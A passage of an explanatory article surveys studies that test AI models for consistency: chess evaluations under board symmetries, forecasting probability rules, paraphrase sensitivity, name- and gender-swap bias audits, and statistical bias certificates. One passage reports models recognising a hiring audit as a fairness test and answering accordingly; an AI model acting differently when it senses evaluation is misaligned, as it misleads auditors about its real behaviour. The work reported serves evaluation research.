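Fluri and colleagues began with chess, where programs already play better than any human. They tested Leela Chess Zero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, turning or reflecting the board doesn't affect the game, so the rating should stay the same. Swapping the two players' positions should also leave the rating for the player to move unchanged. A player's rating should stay the same after they make the only legal move, and about the same after they make the move the program recommends as best.

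| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Players swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but in one game between masters, Leela recommended a move for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%. Eight times as much search reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An evolutionary algorithm that generated positions to maximise the inconsistency found up to nine times as many of the larger failures as random sampling.

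For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues compiled 380 questions in 1,220 variants, mostly from an existing dataset, and tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on them. The models' numerical probabilities also vary between runs, so the researchers took the median of several runs. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2.

| Check | Question sets | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
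|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or fall over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The researchers asked the identical question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations. Bayes' rule requires P(A | B) · P(B) to equal P(B | A) · P(A). Its score is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of only 0.04 counts as a strong violation. For negation, the forecasts for a statement and its opposite have to add up to 20 points more or less than 100%. The last row therefore can't be compared directly with the first, although it makes Bayes' rule look like much the hardest check.

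In one legal test, a small language model predicted whether each of 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights contained a violation. When the researchers paraphrased a randomly chosen fact, the prediction changed only when the model had been close to 50%. When they paraphrased the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped. In a test of bail decisions, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects, along with ten altered versions of each that were clearly better or worse than the original. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail for the real record but granted it for a worse one.

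### Ten checks on forecasters

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the forecasting tests to ten rules and replaced the separate violation scores with a common unit. They treat forecasts as prices for bets and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee against the model, whatever happens. If the model gives probability p to an event and q to its negation, the profit is

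−2 · ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The profit is zero when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% allow a profit of 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to a total ten points away from 100%, but they allow a profit of 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near certainty.

The results for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, include:

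| Check | Rule | Violations, 200 question sets from forecasting sites | Violations, 300 question sets from news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | two wordings get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional | P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

The deadline relation is a case of the consequence rule. It is an inequality, which is easier to satisfy by chance, and even random numbers would satisfy it at least half the time. Its lower violation rate therefore doesn't show that the model handles deadlines better than negation.

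Evidence on later models is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two similar checks, one for outcomes that imply each other and one for outcomes that exclude each other. Both checks compare outcomes of a single event, whereas Paleka and colleagues asked every question separately, which may explain part of the difference. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) still treats inconsistency as a problem, and gives the example of a candidate whose chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote must not be lower than the chance of winning by at least 5%.

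A consistent forecaster can still be wrong. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that answers 50% to everything passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. By our calculation, it passes seven of the ten checks. One of the three it fails is the conditional check, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. A model could even pass all ten by inventing one detailed future and giving a probability of 100% to every event in it and 0% to every other event, even if that future never happens.

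The more consistent models in the study also tended to be more accurate, but this did not hold for every rule. The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Violations of the conditional rule correlated with this error at 0.92 on one question set and 0.71 on the other. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation.

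Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts afterwards to satisfy a rule made them more consistent on that rule but no more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* reports gains in both consistency and accuracy when a model reconciles related forecasts by examining the reasoning behind them. Training a model on the outcomes of forecasts can also make it more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that when Chandak and colleagues trained a model this way, its guaranteed losses to a trader fell, although the training did not target consistency.

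### The same question in other words

Questions with known answers show what rewording does to accuracy. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on 2,781 questions from four benchmarks, with paraphrases of each question. They removed randomness from the models' answers as far as possible. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but individual results changed far more often. These are the figures for GPT-4.1:

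| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority over all wordings | Original result differs from majority | At least two different results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 1,129 | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 511 | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 989 | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 152 | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

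On SimpleQA, the result changed for about one question in seven, but accuracy hardly changed because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On the two factual benchmarks, a result can be correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some changes are between a wrong answer and no answer. Larger models were more consistent in the Qwen 3 family, and step-by-step reasoning also improved consistency. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates of change may be lower for current models.

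Faghih and colleagues also had models paraphrase a question before answering it. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers on SimpleQA, but the method can also increase errors. For GPT-3.5-turbo, correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and incorrect ones from 39.5% to 68.2%, because the model declined to answer far less often.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), however, found no clear effect of wording in dilemmas such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour painting out of the rain first. Across 262 prompts and their paraphrases, none of four models reliably changed how often it put the living being first. But this result concerns overall rates, and the GPT-4.1 figures show that a rate can stay stable while many individual answers change.

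*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes earlier work that tested models with questions from the World Values Survey. Every model was sensitive to paraphrasing and to the order of the answer options, though larger models were generally less so.

### Changing the name

Economists have tested employers for decades by sending out identical résumés under different names. In the best-known experiment, from 2004, résumés with names common among White Americans got 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated this design with 14 language models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings, where the two applications in a pair differed only in the name, and answered "yes" or "no" for each applicant.

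| Model | Released | Gap in callbacks | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 2.12 points for White names | 1,396 (5.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 3.01 points for Black names | 3,643 (15.2%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 0.67 points for Black names | 547 (2.3%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 0.14 points for Black names, not significant | – |

Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names and none significantly favoured White names. Gender showed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations, but only one model represents the older generation.

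The 2.12-point gap in callback rates understates how often changing the name changes the decision. With GPT-3.5-turbo, only the White applicant got a callback in 953 pairs, and only the Black applicant did in 443. The gap reflects the difference of 510 pairs, but all 1,396 pairs violate the requirement that a changed name leave the decision unchanged. Race may not explain all of these violations, since a model might also treat two White-coded names differently. An auditor would have to swap such names to find out.

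Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that names had almost no effect on the responses of five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, applicants with Black names were rated 0.047 points higher than those with White names, and their callback rate was 0.2 points lower, a difference within the margin of error.

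This is good evidence against large average effects, but weaker evidence that names never matter. The audit used only 12 basic profiles for each field, and few of them may have been close enough to the cut-off for a name to change the decision. Names are also a weak signal of race, as Vohra and Ravikiran note, and the results may not apply to dialect or photographs.

The order of the list mattered at least as much as the names. The first of four candidates ranked 0.11 places higher on average, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects may be due to chance. When the models were given the same application under four names and later asked to explain the request in their own words, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They had ranked all four applicants equally every time, but they did the same when the applications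 differed only in a hobby. Equal ranks in such a test therefore reveal little about the effect of race, so Vohra and Ravikiran drew their conclusions from disguised lists of applicants with different qualifications.

The researchers also caught an error in their own work. A reworded prompt seemed to lower the scores of Black applicants by 0.32 points, but the two groups had received different applications, so all else was not equal. When they compared matching applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

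The direction of bias can depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), job postings with inclusive language led models to favour non-White candidates, while postings that stressed cultural fit led them to favour White ones. An audit that used only one posting could have found bias in either direction. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) analyses nearly a million résumé summaries and reports rare but consequential effects that a smaller audit could have missed.

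### Compared with what?

Changing a name or a pronoun also changes the wording, and wording affects models' answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, it changed 14.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

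They therefore recommend comparing every such edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. Matching the amount matters because larger paraphrases can change more answers. In one test, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text and 14% when it altered 60%. Comparing the edit only with repeated runs of the original prompt is not enough. In a study of medical triage, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the random variation between runs, but only 2 of those 14 exceeded the effect of a paraphrase.

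Comparing gender swaps with paraphrases shows whether gender has a special effect, but not whether the relation holds. A patient whose diagnosis changes after a gender swap has been treated inconsistently, even if rewording the sentence would also have changed it. The 14.9% are therefore still violations of "same answer after a gender swap". The developer learns from the paraphrase figure only that a remedy aimed at gender alone would probably miss the cause.

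The method can still detect bias. Yang and colleagues gave 4,472 short biographies to Qwen3-32B and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. Most biographies made the profession so clear that the answer stayed the same, and the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher for the gender swap than for a paraphrase. An auditor who counted only changed answers could easily have dismissed the effect.

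Changing the gender in a prompt should sometimes change the answer, for instance if the question is about prostate cancer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore labels about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the demographic detail matters for a correct response. Its training method rewards equal treatment only on pairs where the detail doesn't matter.

### What a statistical certificate covers

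The tests above find violations on chosen prompts. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers a guarantee for untested prompts drawn from a stated distribution. An earlier version, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), explains why the guarantee has to be statistical. Verifiers that give absolute proofs need access to a network's weights and don't scale to language models. A proof of fairness on every prompt would also fail, because some of the many possible prompts will always produce a biased answer.

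The procedure in *Lumos* (2025) starts with a few prompts that differ only in the person's demographic group. A program draws a random prefix, adds it to the start of each prompt, and collects the model's answers. An automatic judge then decides whether the answers treat the groups differently. After many draws, the method calculates bounds on the probability that the answers are unbiased. For example, if 300 independent draws all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that this probability is at least 99%.

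That 99% applies to the original prompts with prefixes drawn from the same distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues used random strings of text, mixtures of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and small changes to a jailbreak's numerical representation inside the model. A certificate for one of these distributions gives no guarantee for another, or for a different question about the same groups. It also allows failures, because if the true probability is 99%, a million draws would produce about 10,000 biased sets of answers.

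The guarantee also depends on how accurately the judge detects bias. Earlier work used a classifier that rates how favourably a text describes people. If the classifier misses a subtle insult, the certificate counts the answer as unbiased, and drawing more samples doesn't correct the mistake.

### Who decides that two prompts mean the same?

Large studies can't check every paraphrase by hand. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used 53,966 questions with five paraphrases each, so a language model had to write them. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases and to judge whether they asked for exactly the same information. A second model then checked that each version implied the other. People reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and agreed that the two questions meant the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on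 the benchmark.

Even a small error rate in paraphrasing can affect many questions. If 5% of paraphrases changed the meaning and every question had five of them, 23% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. A faulty paraphrase doesn't always change the answer, and a majority vote can outweigh one that does, but the share of questions with at least two different results is sensitive to such faults. The conclusions of Faghih and colleagues did not change when several judges screened the paraphrases more strictly.

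A small manual check can miss paraphrases that change the meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* reports an inspection of 50 paraphrases that found no change of meaning, but this result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* describes false alarms as a major challenge that probably cannot be eliminated completely, because language is ambiguous.

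Small changes in meaning can also add up over a series of paraphrases. "Some customers complained" is close to "several customers complained", which is close to "many customers complained", and a few more steps lead to "most customers complained". If a judge accepts each step, the relation requires the model to give the same answer for the first and last sentences, as with any chain of close inputs. Faghih and colleagues prevented such chains within a set by comparing every paraphrase directly with the original.

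In a test of consistency, faulty paraphrases make the model look less reliable than it is, because the test counts a justified change in its answer as an inconsistency. They have the opposite effect in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, where they inflate the measured effect of harmless rewording and so make a real bias harder to detect. Yang and colleagues warn that no rewording of a medical case is certain to preserve its meaning, since a slight change of emphasis can make a patient seem less reliable or a different diagnosis more plausible.
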